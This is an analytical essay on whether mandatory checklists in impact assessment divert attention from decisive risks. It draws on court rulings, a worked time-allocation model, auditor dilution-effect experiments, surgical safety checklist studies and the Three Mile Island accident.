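# Mandatory checklists in impact assessment and attention to decisive risks

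## Required factors, discretionary factors and limited attention

An impact assessment is a structured study of the likely effects of a project, rule or product, completed before a government approves it or a company releases it. Governments carry out these studies, or require companies to do so, for airports, mines, new regulations and, more recently, some AI systems. Lawmakers who require an assessment can list the factors the assessor must cover or leave the choice to the assessor.

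People who favour mandatory lists fear that assessors left to their own judgment will miss something important, through haste or ignorance or because the answer would be unwelcome. Critics fear that an assessor who has to write about forty topics will have less time for the two or three that decide the outcome. Both fears are reasonable, and which should count for more in a given field is an empirical question. Direct evidence is thin, and nobody appears to have measured the effect for the release of AI systems. Indirect evidence may concern what assessors attend to, what they write down or how projects turn out. A thick file proves little about attention, and close attention does not guarantee a good outcome. Court rulings on the duty to consider are evidence about paperwork, because judges read the file after the event and cannot observe how hard anyone thought.

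A must-consider list is a set of factors that an assessor or decision-maker is legally required to consider. Under discretionary consideration, the assessor may choose which factors to examine. Most regimes combine the two, requiring a few factors and leaving wide discretion over the rest.

A decisive risk is one of the few hazards that account for most of the expected harm in a given case, where expected harm means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For a large dam, collapse would probably be a decisive risk and dust from the construction lorries would not. Assessors can fail to deal with a decisive risk by never examining it at all, which is omission. They can also examine it too briefly because minor factors have used up their time, which is resource dilution. Omission leaves a gap in the file that an outsider can find. Resource dilution is harder to detect, because the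 decisive risk has its own heading, and only a reader who knows the subject can tell that the four pages under that heading should have been forty. (Psychologists use the similar term "dilution effect" for a finding about judgment: irrelevant information makes people's judgments less extreme. Resource dilution concerns hours, and it could occur even if the assessor's judgment were perfect.)

### What a duty to consider demands

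English judges sort factors into three classes, which Lord Justice Simon Brown set out in 1995: those a decision-maker must consider, those they must not consider, and those they may consider if they think it right. The factors on a must-consider list belong to the first class, and discretionary factors belong to the third. The UK Supreme Court (2020) applied this scheme in *Friends of the Earth v Heathrow*, a dispute over a third runway at Heathrow Airport.

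In June 2018 the Secretary of State for Transport adopted a national policy statement in favour of the runway. Section 10 of the Planning Act 2008 required him to have regard to the desirability of mitigating climate change and adapting to it, so climate change was a "must" factor. The campaign groups Friends of the Earth and Plan B Earth argued that he had broken the law by leaving out the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed its decision, according to the UKSC Blog's *R (on the application of Friends of the Earth Ltd and others)* (2020). The justices placed the treaty in the "may" class because Parliament had not written it into domestic law. They also found that the minister had considered it, relying on the carbon targets in the Climate Change Act 2008 and on the advice of the government's independent climate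 advisers, and had rationally decided that he need go no further.

Decision-makers must still consider some factors in the "may" class. The UK Supreme Court adopted a 1981 passage in which Cooke, a New Zealand judge, wrote that some matters are "so obviously material" to a particular decision that the legislature cannot have intended anyone to ignore them. The test is irrationality, which English lawyers call the *Wednesbury* test after a 1948 case. An omission is unlawful only if no reasonable decision-maker could have made it, which is hard for a challenger to show. Cooke added that a factor does not become compulsory merely because many people, including the judges, would have considered it. The court also said that a decision-maker has no duty to work through every conceivably relevant factor and consciously discard each one.

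The case shows how much this can leave to discretion. Aircraft warm the climate through nitrogen oxides, water vapour, soot and condensation trails as well as carbon dioxide. A witness from an environmental group put the total effect of aircraft at 1.9 times that of their carbon dioxide alone, measured as radiative forcing (a change in the planet's energy balance). On his figure, nearly half of the warming effect came from sources other than carbon dioxide, though he accepted that the effects remain uncertain and that the measure is unsuitable for forecasting. Nobody in the appeal disputed that these other emissions belonged in the "may" class, so the minister could lawfully leave them out unless doing so was irrational.

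Australian judges ask a similar question, and their leading case is a clear example of omission. A case note in the *Federal Law Review*, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), sets out the facts. Aboriginal claimants sought land in the Alligator Rivers region of the Northern Territory, where the mining company Peko-Wallsend had found a rich uranium deposit called Ranger 68. Peko's representative was vague about the deposit's location at the public inquiry, and the Land Commissioner thought it was in the middle of the company's exploration area. It was actually in the extreme eastern corner, inside the land he then recommended for grant, so his report understated the harm to the company. Peko wrote to the minister to correct the mistake. After two changes of minister, officials gave the new minister a summary of pending claims that mentioned neither the deposit nor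 Peko's letters, and he approved the grant relying on that summary. Peko had the decision set aside, and the High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed the minister's appeal.

Justice Mason stated in this case that failing to consider a factor makes a decision unlawful only if the decision-maker had a duty to consider it, not just permission. Judges find that duty by interpreting the statute. Where its wording leaves the discretion open, they find a duty only if the Act's subject matter, scope and purpose imply one. Here the Act obliged the Commissioner to comment on any detriment that a grant would cause. The judges inferred that the minister had to consider those comments, and to do so using the most current information available to him. Mason reasoned that the legislature had not wanted the minister to overlook crucial considerations that weighed against a grant. This is the main argument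 for must-consider lists in general, and the duty worked as intended here because it covered a fact that could well have changed the decision.

Mason also limited the duty. A court will not set aside a decision over a factor so insignificant that it could not have materially affected the result. Justice Brennan similarly wrote that a minister need not consider every minor detail, only the salient facts that give a matter its shape and substance. A minister also need not read everything personally and may rely on a summary of the relevant facts, according to a passage quoted in an online digest of the case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*. In practice, this moves the risk of omission to whoever writes the summary.

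American judges work from a different text, the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down agency actions that are "arbitrary and capricious". The U.S. Supreme Court gave that phrase its modern meaning in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety agency, had withdrawn a rule requiring carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, because it concluded that too many people would detach the belts for the rule to do much good. The Court reasoned that this finding, even if correct, justified only disallowing detachable belts as a way to comply, since the agency itself still regarded airbags as effective. The agency's statement of reasons did not mention the option of requiring airbags alone.

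The Court held that an agency normally acts arbitrarily if it has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or given an explanation that runs counter to the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise. American lawyers still start from this passage, and Pierce (2026) quotes it at length as the account of a reviewing court's duty. The phrase about an important aspect matters most for decisive risks, because it can cover a hazard that no legislator thought to list. The justices said that agencies need not examine every conceivable alternative, and stressed that airbags were a technology already within the existing rule. They sent the matter back for further consideration without ordering the agency to require airbags.

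On paper the American test looks easier for a challenger to meet than the British one, because "important" is a lower bar than "so obviously material that omission is irrational", but the two cases are too different to establish that it is easier in practice. Both tests apply only when somebody notices the omission and is able to sue, a weakness the judges did not have to discuss. Peko knew exactly where its uranium lay, but if nobody outside the assessment team has thought of a hazard, nobody will sue over its omission, and a list written in advance may be the only legal safeguard.

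When legislators name factors, American judges expect an agency to consider each one separately. *Public Citizen v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2004) concerned safety regulations for commercial vehicles. According to LexPlug's *Public Citizen v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Case Brief*, a study aid, the federal appeals court held that considering vehicle safety does not discharge a duty to consider driver health, even though the two overlap. A study aid is a weak source for the detail of a judgment, but the point is consistent with *State Farm*, where the justices also faulted the car safety agency for dismissing a continuous, non-detachable belt as part of a broader category instead of analysing it separately. An assessor given a list of twenty named factors therefore cannot safely group them under five themes.

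### Why officials document every item

Judges usually stop once they find that an official considered a factor. In the Heathrow case, the UK Supreme Court said that the weight of a factor is normally a matter for the decision-maker, who may give it no weight at all if that is rational. Mason had said much the same in *Peko-Wallsend*. For the United States, Bolinder (2026) says that a court should leave even an apparently unwise decision alone if the agency has explained it and connected it rationally to the purpose of the statute, but that a judge must first decide independently whether the agency had legal authority to act. There is a good constitutional reason for this restraint, because legislators gave the decision to a minister or an agency, and a court that re-weighed the factors would be taking it over.

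*Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), decided by the High Court of Australia, shows how little weight an official may give to a claim they are required to consider. A citizen of South Sudan had lost his Australian visa after a criminal conviction. He asked the government to restore it, and wrote that he would face torture and death if he had to return. The judges held that the official handling his request had to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" what he had written. The court repeated this wording in a later judgment, and noted that the duty exists even though the statute does not expressly impose it. In the 2022 case, the official had set the claim aside without deciding whether it was true, because the man could apply for a separate protection visa and other officials would examine the danger then. The judges accepted this as sufficient. They found that the official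 had met the four requirements by relying on the official's written reasons, which said so.

Omitting an item, or getting it wrong, is much more dangerous to a decision. In the Federal Court of Australia case *Lu v Minister for Immigration & Multicultural & Indigenous Affairs* (2004), the minister had cancelled the visa of a man sentenced to six and a half years in prison for four armed robberies. The briefing paper misstated his sentences for drug offences committed in prison. It gave a total of nine months for convictions in 1993 and 1997, but the 1993 convictions had led to fines and the 1997 convictions to three concurrent one-month terms. The paper also failed to mention that the drug was cannabis. The minister's lawyer conceded that the minister had to consider the criminal record. The judge at first instance thought that the robberies had plainly decided the matter and that the drug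 offences had played little part, if any.

Two of the three appeal judges nevertheless declared the decision void. Under their test, the challenger need only show that the error deprived him of the possibility of a better result, not that a correct paper would probably have changed the minister's mind. Chief Justice Black found that possibility in the paper's estimate of how likely the man was to reoffend, which rested partly on the misstated sentences. The ruling is easy to defend given what was at stake for the man, but a government lawyer who read it would still conclude that an error about a lesser item can invalidate a decision that rests on a much larger one.

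Together, these rulings give officials a fairly clear incentive to cover minor required factors before studying the largest hazard further. An official with one afternoon left can write a paragraph on each of five minor required factors still missing from the file, or she can read further on the largest hazard. If she leaves out a required factor, a challenger can point to the gap and argue that it might have mattered. If she stops reading too early on the largest hazard, a challenger has to persuade a judge that her treatment of it was irrational or her explanation incoherent, which is much harder when the file contains several competent pages on the subject. A cautious official will therefore write the five paragraphs. *State Farm* strengthens the incentive to write them before the decision, because the justices refused to accept reasons that the agency's lawyers supplied afterwards.

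The UK Supreme Court recognised this danger in the Heathrow case. One of the campaigners' complaints was that the environmental report the government had published for consultation did not mention the Paris Agreement. The justices answered that public authorities need editorial discretion over such reports, because without it officials would draft defensively and give the public so much unhelpful detail that readers would "lose sight of the wood for the trees". This is probably as direct a statement of resource dilution as a court will make, although the justices were thinking more of readers' attention than of assessors' time. Their claim is a prediction by experienced judges about how officials would behave under a stricter rule, and they cited no measurements to support it.

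The incentive also has limits. Mason accepted that a court could intervene where a decision-maker gives an important factor no weight, or a trivial one great weight, though he preferred to treat such decisions as unreasonable and urged caution. Ticking a box does not meet the requirement to "evaluate", and the agency in *State Farm* lost partly because it did not explain itself. These rulings therefore encourage assessors to write a short, reasoned paragraph on every item. One such paragraph takes little time, but the burden of a long list depends on the number of items and the hours the assessor has.

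### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show how omission and resource dilution trade off. An assessor has 100 hours to review twenty hazards. Two have an expected loss of 100 each, and the other eighteen have an expected loss of 1 each. Without any review, the total expected loss is 218, with 92% coming from the two large hazards. Suppose that *h* hours of review cut a hazard's expected loss from *v* to *v*·exp(−*kh*), where *k* measures how quickly review reduces the loss. With *k* = 0.05, each hour removes about 5% of the remaining loss, and halving the loss takes about fourteen hours.

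An assessor who splits the time evenly gives each hazard five hours. This reduces every loss by 22%, leaving a total of 218·exp(−0.25) = 169.8. Ninety of the hundred hours go to hazards that hardly matter, which is an example of resource dilution.

An assessor with good judgment who was free to allocate the time would ignore the eighteen small hazards and spend 50 hours on each large one. That would leave a loss of 200·exp(−2.5) + 18 = 34.4, the lowest possible with 100 hours. (An hour on a small hazard would be worth spending only after each large hazard had received about 92.) But an assessor with this freedom might overlook one of the large hazards and give all 100 hours to the other, which would leave a loss of 100 + 100·exp(−5) + 18 = 118.7. With these numbers, that is still less than the loss from the even split, but missing both large hazards would be worse than the even split, leaving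 a loss of more than 200.

A tiered list, which requires a brief look at every item and full analysis of only some, is a compromise. If the assessor spends one hour on every hazard and 40 more on each large one, the tiered list leaves 200·exp(−2.05) + 18·exp(−0.05) = 42.9. That is about 8.5 more than a short list that contains both large hazards leaves, and about 76 less than one that misses a large hazard. If *p* is the chance of missing one, the short list leaves 34.4 + 84.3*p* on average, so the tiered list is better once *p* exceeds about 10%.

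| How the assessor uses 100 hours | Loss remaining, *k* = 0.05 | Loss remaining, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five hours on each of the twenty hazards | 169.8 | 1.5 |
| 50 hours on each large hazard | 34.4 | 18.0 |
| One large hazard missed, 100 hours on the other | 118.7 | 118.0 |
| One hour on every hazard, 40 more on each large one | 42.9 | 6.6 |

The ranking changes when *k* rises to 1, so that a single hour removes 63% of a hazard's loss. Five hours now remove almost all of it. The even split leaves a loss of 1.5, while the short list leaves 18 because it ignores the eighteen small hazards. Since the formula uses *k* only multiplied by hours, raising *k* to 1 has the same effect as keeping it at 0.05 and raising the budget from 100 hours to 2,000. The even split overtakes the short list at a *k* of about 0.5, or a budget of about 1,000 hours. In this model, a long list therefore does harm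 only when hours are scarce relative to the difficulty of the work.

These results depend on several assumptions. The budget is assumed to be fixed, although a longer legal list may in reality force a developer to pay for more staff. The results also assume that every hazard responds to review at the same rate, that work on one hazard teaches the assessor nothing about another, and that somebody acts on the findings. The even split also exaggerates the demands of a must-consider list, because no judge in the cases above required equal time for every factor. The High Court of Australia expressly said that the necessary effort varies with relevance, among other things. An assessor who fully uses that freedom is already close to the tiered list, but one who fears a challenge over every item may drift towards the even split. The rulings cannot show how many assessors do so.

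The most fragile assumption is that the one-hour look always identifies the large hazards. If it catches only half of those that the short list would have missed, *p* must be above about 17% for the tiered list to be the better choice. If it catches none, *p* must be above 64%, and the brief looks are mostly wasted time. Real assessors are not given the expected losses, so they must judge which hazards are large from the brief look itself, and an unfamiliar or technically obscure hazard may well seem minor after an hour.

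## Experiments on checklists and risk judgment

The worked example above assumed that the only drawback of a long list is the time it takes an assessor. Psychology experiments suggest that irrelevant facts can also make a person's judgment less extreme, even when that person has plenty of time.

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) named this pattern in *The Dilution Effect*. In one of their studies, social work students estimated how likely a client was to be a child abuser. Students who read only a troubling fact about the man, such as his violent sexual fantasies, gave higher estimates than students who also read the irrelevant detail that he managed a hardware store.

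Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief, the odds of fraud after learning a fact equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio. That ratio is how common the fact is among fraudulent companies divided by how common it is among honest ones. An irrelevant fact has a ratio of 1, so it should not change the odds. Many people seem to do something closer to averaging. If two facts each point to fraud with a strength of 4 on a five-point scale, their average is 4. Adding two facts of strength 0 lowers the average to 2, even though the evidence of fraud is as strong as before.

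Psychologists disagree about the cause of the dilution effect. Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017) describe two explanations in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*. The first is that people judge by resemblance, so they lower their estimate when told that a client manages a hardware store because he then looks less like the typical abuser. The second is that the experiment itself produces the effect, because participants assume that a researcher would not mention a fact without a reason. Eilifsen and his co-authors prefer the first explanation for auditors, who sort relevant from irrelevant evidence every day. The second would be at least as worrying for must-consider lists, since a legislature that names a factor really is telling the assessor that it matters. The comparison is imperfect because a factor named in a statute is usually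 minor in the case at hand, whereas most of these experiments used facts with no predictive value.

### Auditors and lists of red flags

Researchers have tested this question most directly on auditors, whose professional standards supply the list. In *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99*, Moyes (2007) reports that an American auditing standard listed 25 warning signs of fraud, known as red flags, and that its replacement listed 42. Moyes also cites a 1986 study in which audit partners judged that only a third of the red flags they considered were significant predictors. Like many statutory lists, an auditor's list therefore contains a few strong items among a larger number of weak ones.

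In an early test, *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud* (Pincus, 1989) compared auditors who completed a questionnaire about possible signs of fraud with auditors who judged without one. According to Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those without it in a case that involved fraud, but the questionnaire made no significant difference in a case without fraud. Ratings were therefore lower only where underestimating the risk was dangerous, which is worse than a general tendency to rate risk low. Pincus could not establish the reason. She suggested that the questionnaire led auditors to weigh good, neutral and bad signs together, while unaided auditors concentrated on the bad ones, or that its users considered fewer relevant facts.

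In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) asked 69 auditors to rate the risk of fraud and then plan the audit, using a real fraud case from the enforcement files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some had a standard risk checklist organised under the headings of the auditing standard, and some had a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures. Auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme designed less effective procedures, measured against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

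Since the company had committed fraud, lower risk ratings were less accurate. But we can't tell from a single fraudulent case whether the checklist made auditors less accurate overall, because a checklist that lowered every rating would make ratings of honest companies more accurate. Asare and Wright also found that higher risk ratings were associated with a stronger wish to consult fraud specialists, but not with better audit procedures. The most likely practical harm of a low rating is therefore that auditors don't consult a specialist.

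Wood's own experiment, published in 2012, tested whether a checklist makes the dilution effect worse. In it, 140 senior auditors from four of the largest accounting firms, with just over three years' experience on average, read about a fictional textbook publisher and rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9. About half of the auditors first received a questionnaire with 19 red flags and had to tick yes or no for each as they read. About half of the auditors read a version of the case that included six irrelevant facts, such as that the company had dropped one of its eleven paid holidays and had benefited from a cut in local property tax. The case also came in a risky and a sounder version. In the risky version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. In the sounder version, managers drew salaries and six of the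 seven directors came from outside.

| Average fraud rating in Wood's experiment (0 to 9) | With questionnaire | Without questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Risky company, relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| Risky company, irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Sounder company, relevant facts only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Sounder company, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 5.37 |

Averaged over the two companies, the irrelevant facts lowered ratings by 0.63 points among auditors with the questionnaire and raised them by 0.15 among those without it. If the questionnaire had no effect, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Wood proposes that a list of red flags gives auditors a picture of the typical fraudulent company, and that they then treat every difference between the client and that picture as a sign of innocence, including the cancelled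 holiday.

The averages in the table make the questionnaire look less harmful than that conclusion suggests. The two groups gave almost the same rating, 6.50 and 6.60, to the risky company with irrelevant facts mixed in, the case closest to a real audit of a fraudulent company. The questionnaire group's ratings fell further because they started higher. Auditors with the questionnaire also separated the risky company from the sounder one more clearly, by 1.42 points on relevant facts alone and 1.68 with irrelevant facts added, compared with 0.46 and 1.23 for auditors without it.

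On average, the questionnaire widened that difference by about 0.7 points, nearly as much as the 0.78-point dilution result. Wood's hypotheses did not cover this comparison, and a rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a one-sided test. The same data therefore weakly support both the claim that the questionnaire made auditors more vulnerable to irrelevant facts and the claim that it helped them tell a risky company from a sound one, which would probably matter more to a regulator.

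Wood also expected the unaided auditors to show the dilution effect, as auditors had in several earlier studies, but they did not. This makes it harder to know how stable the effect is across cases.

Shortage of time cannot explain these results. Wood set no time limit, and auditors with the questionnaire took an average of 26 minutes, compared with 23 for the others. A 1997 experiment by Glover, which both Wood and Eilifsen and colleagues cite, found that time pressure reduced the dilution effect. Resource dilution, where minor factors use up the assessor's time, should get worse under time pressure. The two problems therefore call for different remedies, and giving an assessor more time might reduce resource dilution without reducing the dilution effect.

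### Who gains from a checklist

The effect of a list may depend on what its user already knows. In *Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments*, Seow (2009) compared 107 participants from the boards and senior ranks of companies in Singapore, nearly all of them directors, with 119 final-year accounting students. Everyone read a description of a fictional listed company, which included six warning signs of fraud and three irrelevant facts. They rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 10 and named the factors that had influenced them. Seow then gave them four more irrelevant facts, including the company's regular donations to charity, and asked for a new rating.

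The directors' average rating fell from 5.50 to 3.64 and the students' from 6.80 to 4.57. These are large drops, given that a panel of auditors and accounting academics had unanimously rated the facts as worthless evidence. The design may explain part of the effect, since people who are given new information and asked to rate again could reasonably infer that the information matters.

About half the participants in each group had a short generic checklist of six red flags, only three of which matched the case. The checklist did not directly change how far ratings fell in either group. With it, a student of average technical knowledge named about 0.6 more of the six warning signs, and weaker students gained the most. It did not help directors name more of the signs, and directors with more technical knowledge tended to name more irrelevant facts when they had it. Seow attributes this to experienced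 people trying to improve on the list with their own theories about fraud.

Seow concludes that the checklist harmed knowledgeable directors, but the evidence for this is weak. The relevant p-values lie between 0.06 and 0.09 on one-sided tests, so chance could explain the result. Most of the directors had also answered a mailing with an 8% response rate. The statistical evidence for the students' gain is much stronger, and it supports the modest claim that lists help people who do not yet know what to look for.

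The way assessors express a risk also matters. In two experiments, Eilifsen and colleagues had some auditors work with probabilities and others with frequencies, meaning numbers of companies out of a larger group. The dilution effect was smaller with frequencies, though it did not disappear. The improvement was greatest when the irrelevant facts were favourable to the client, which is useful because a fraudster has reason to supply favourable facts. The researchers suggest that counting cases is easier than handling probabilities and leaves more capacity for setting irrelevant facts aside.

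Their preparations also showed that it can be hard to decide what belongs on a list. Seven experienced audit managers in Norway classified 41 fraud-related factors and did not always agree on which were relevant. Legislators may find this even harder, because they often write lists for hazards with a much shorter history than fraud, which auditors have studied for decades.

### What people miss without a list

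The best-known experimental evidence for complete lists comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). Participants saw a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail, for a car that would not start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine faults and vandalism, plus one for all other problems. Participants estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch.

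People who saw the full tree assigned an average probability of 0.078 to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had assigned a total of 0.390. If the second group had fully accounted for the missing branches, they would have assigned about 0.468 to "all other problems". They assigned 0.140, so only about a sixth of the missing probability moved to that category. A third group, whose tree left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine faults, assigned it 0.227 when fully accounting for the missing branches would have given 0.611.

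Experienced mechanics did better, but they still underestimated what their tree left out. When it omitted the starting system, ignition and vandalism, they assigned a probability of 0.215 to "all other problems". Based on the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree, they should have assigned 0.441. They recovered about 40% of the probability that belonged to the omitted branches.

Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, offered a less alarming explanation for part of this result. They argued that people stretch the remaining branches to cover the missing causes, for example by counting a dead starter motor under "battery". In an impact assessment, this would matter less than overlooking a hazard entirely, because a hazard under the wrong heading may still get some study.

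Even with that correction, the experiment provides evidence about omission, which the auditor experiments hardly address. It suggests that assessors do not reliably supply what a document leaves out, which is a reason to require the important items by law. It is also a reason not to trust any list too far. A must-consider list can leave things out, as the pruned tree did, and an assessor who works through all its headings may underestimate the hazards its drafters never thought of. A catch-all item such as "any other significant risk" is a partial remedy at best, since the tree included one, "all other problems", and most people gave it too little weight.

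Breaking a judgment into required parts can also help under some conditions. Fraud specialists often group red flags into a triangle of incentive, opportunity and attitude. In *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors' Sensitivity to Fraud Cues* (Wilks and Zimbelman, 2004), some audit managers rated these three separately before giving an overall rating of fraud risk, while others gave only the overall rating. Managers who rated the parts first responded more to information about incentive and opportunity when it pointed to a low risk of fraud. When it pointed to a high risk, the two groups were equally responsive.

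The exercise therefore helped auditors recognise reassuring evidence but had no measurable effect on their response to alarming evidence. This is useful because time saved on safe clients can go to dangerous ones, but the result does not show that separate headings make assessors more alert to a decisive risk. Moyes quotes Wilks and Zimbelman as expecting that checklists built around the fraud triangle would help auditors process signs of fraud, but their results support this only for reassuring signs.

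Other research on checklists is mixed. In Seow's review of the literature, two studies found that prompts reduced biases caused by faulty memory, two found that prompts improved judgments, and another found that a list of red flags made its users more sensitive to the items on it. A further study found no improvement when auditors judged whether a company would stay in business. An experimental thesis, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, reports encouraging results from prompting auditors to link a client's red flags to its managers' goals. Unlike a column of yes-or-no boxes, that prompt requires a line of reasoning. Lists seem good for reminding people of things but much less dependable when people have to combine their findings into one judgment.

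### A list of actions in the operating theatre

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery, where the outcome is whether patients survive. The surgical safety checklist of the World Health Organization (WHO) has 19 items. The surgical team stops to go through it before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms, for instance, the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks that any necessary antibiotics have been given in the last hour, and counts the instruments and sponges at the end.

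*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reported the pilot, which took place at eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor. The hospitals recorded results for 3,733 patients before adopting the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%. In 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures, and found no statistically significant change in deaths or complications.

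| Study | Setting | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Eight pilot hospitals worldwide | 1.5%, 0.8% | 11.0%, 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 0.71%, 0.65% | 3.86%, 3.82% |

The checklist may still have helped in Ontario. The estimated odds of death fell by 9%, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 1%. If the observed fall in deaths was real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths over three months. But the study rules out, with reasonable confidence, anything like the near-halving of deaths in the pilot.

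The gap may have more than one cause. The pilot may have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and staff may take more care when they know researchers are watching, with or without a checklist. The measured changes in behaviour also look rather small for such a large fall in deaths. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose only from about 34% to 57%. Ontario also had less room for improvement, because its death rate before the checklist was already below the pilot's rate after it. At the pilot's high-income sites alone, the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% was not statistically significant.

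Leape (2014), a surgeon and patient safety researcher, gave another explanation in an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum*. He thought that many Ontario teams had probably not used the checklist properly, although their hospitals reported almost complete compliance. Ticking the boxes doesn't protect patients unless the team performs the actions, and Leape argued that changing a team's habits takes longer than three months. Pickering and colleagues (2013) found a similar gap when they observed nearly 300 operations for *Compliance and Use of the World Health Organization Checklist in UK Operating Theatres*. Teams paused for the check before the incision in about 87% of operations, but covered all the required information in only about 55% of those pauses. They carried out the final check at the end of surgery in about 9% of operations. These observations suggest that compliance figures like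 Ontario's, which were based on paperwork, may be weak evidence of attention.

Later studies are more favourable to the checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in two Norwegian hospitals that introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in random order, a stronger design than a before-and-after comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of procedures. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the study was too small to distinguish that change from chance. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes and colleagues, 2017) covers South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of training and support. Between 2010 and 2013, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at those hospitals and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the state's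 other hospitals. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better managed than those that do not, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference.

Together, these studies make it likely that a short list of actions can reduce surgical harm when teams actually carry them out. They give much less reason to expect the same benefit from a legal requirement to report compliance.

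The surgical checklist also differs from an auditor's list of red flags in that it lists actions to take rather than factors to weigh. Each of its nineteen items has a known correct response, such as giving the antibiotic or counting the sponges. Completing one item does not make the others less effective, and nobody has to combine the answers into an overall estimate. A red flag has no correct response of its own, so the auditor must decide how much it should count in light of the other evidence. The auditor experiments found problems with this weighing, which the surgical checklist almost entirely avoids.

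Most must-consider lists in impact assessment are lists of factors, such as climate change or driver health, and do not specify what the assessor should do if they find a problem. The surgical results therefore offer little direct support for such lists. They would support requiring a particular test or inspection that has already been shown to work.

An organisation can separate collecting information from weighing it. Wood suggests that a senior auditor could complete the fraud questionnaire and pass it to a more experienced manager, who would judge the risk. She also suggests calculating the first risk rating mechanically from the ticked boxes. Either change would make the questionnaire more like a list of actions for the person who fills it in. Wood did not test these proposals, and a mechanical score would be only as good as the weights chosen for each item.

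### From individual judgments to institutions

Most participants in the auditor experiments worked alone on a short fictional case, and Wood limited hers to about half an hour. A real audit takes many hours over several days, and an environmental assessment can take a team months. A longer process contains far more irrelevant information, which could worsen the dilution effect, but it also gives people time to notice a mistake. Wood acknowledges that she cannot tell from her experiment which influence is stronger.

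Institutions also have layers of review, which may remove some individual errors. Wood and Eilifsen et al. both cite a 1999 study by Shelton in which experienced audit managers and partners were less prone than senior auditors to let irrelevant information dilute their judgments. Senior reviewers might therefore correct a junior assessor's diluted rating, but they often see only what the junior has written. In the Australian uranium case, the minister relied on a summary that did not mention the deposit, and better judgment would not have supplied the missing information.

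Evidence on accountability is inconsistent. In two 1997 experiments, making auditors answerable for their judgments did not affect the dilution effect, but Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006) found that it changed the effect's frequency and size. None of these experiments reproduced the pressure on an official who fears a court challenge over a missing item.

A more accurate risk rating may not change the decisions that follow. An auditor who rates fraud risk at 6.5 instead of 7 may still order the same investigation, and Asare and Wright found that risk ratings did not predict better procedures. But a slightly lower rating could change the response if it falls just under the level at which a firm calls in specialists.

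These experiments are therefore most useful for showing that certain errors are possible and for suggesting who is most likely to make them. A designer of assessments could reasonably infer that novices need prompts more than experts do, and that irrelevant material can do harm even when there is time to read it. The experiments cannot show how large either effect would be in a government department, or whether omission does more harm than dilution there. That would take an experiment unlike any described here, in which researchers give whole assessment teams either a list or a free choice of factors, place a decisive risk in the case, and record how many teams find it and what they do next.

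## Three Mile Island and the ranking of safety requirements

No regulator has run such an experiment, but an accident in 1979 led investigators to ask a similar question about an entire industry. At about four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

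According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission), the light on the operators' panel showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators had trained for other kinds of emergency. One instrument suggested that the cooling system was too full, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and roughly half of the reactor core melted. The commission concluded that poor training and mistaken decisions had helped turn a minor incident into a major accident.

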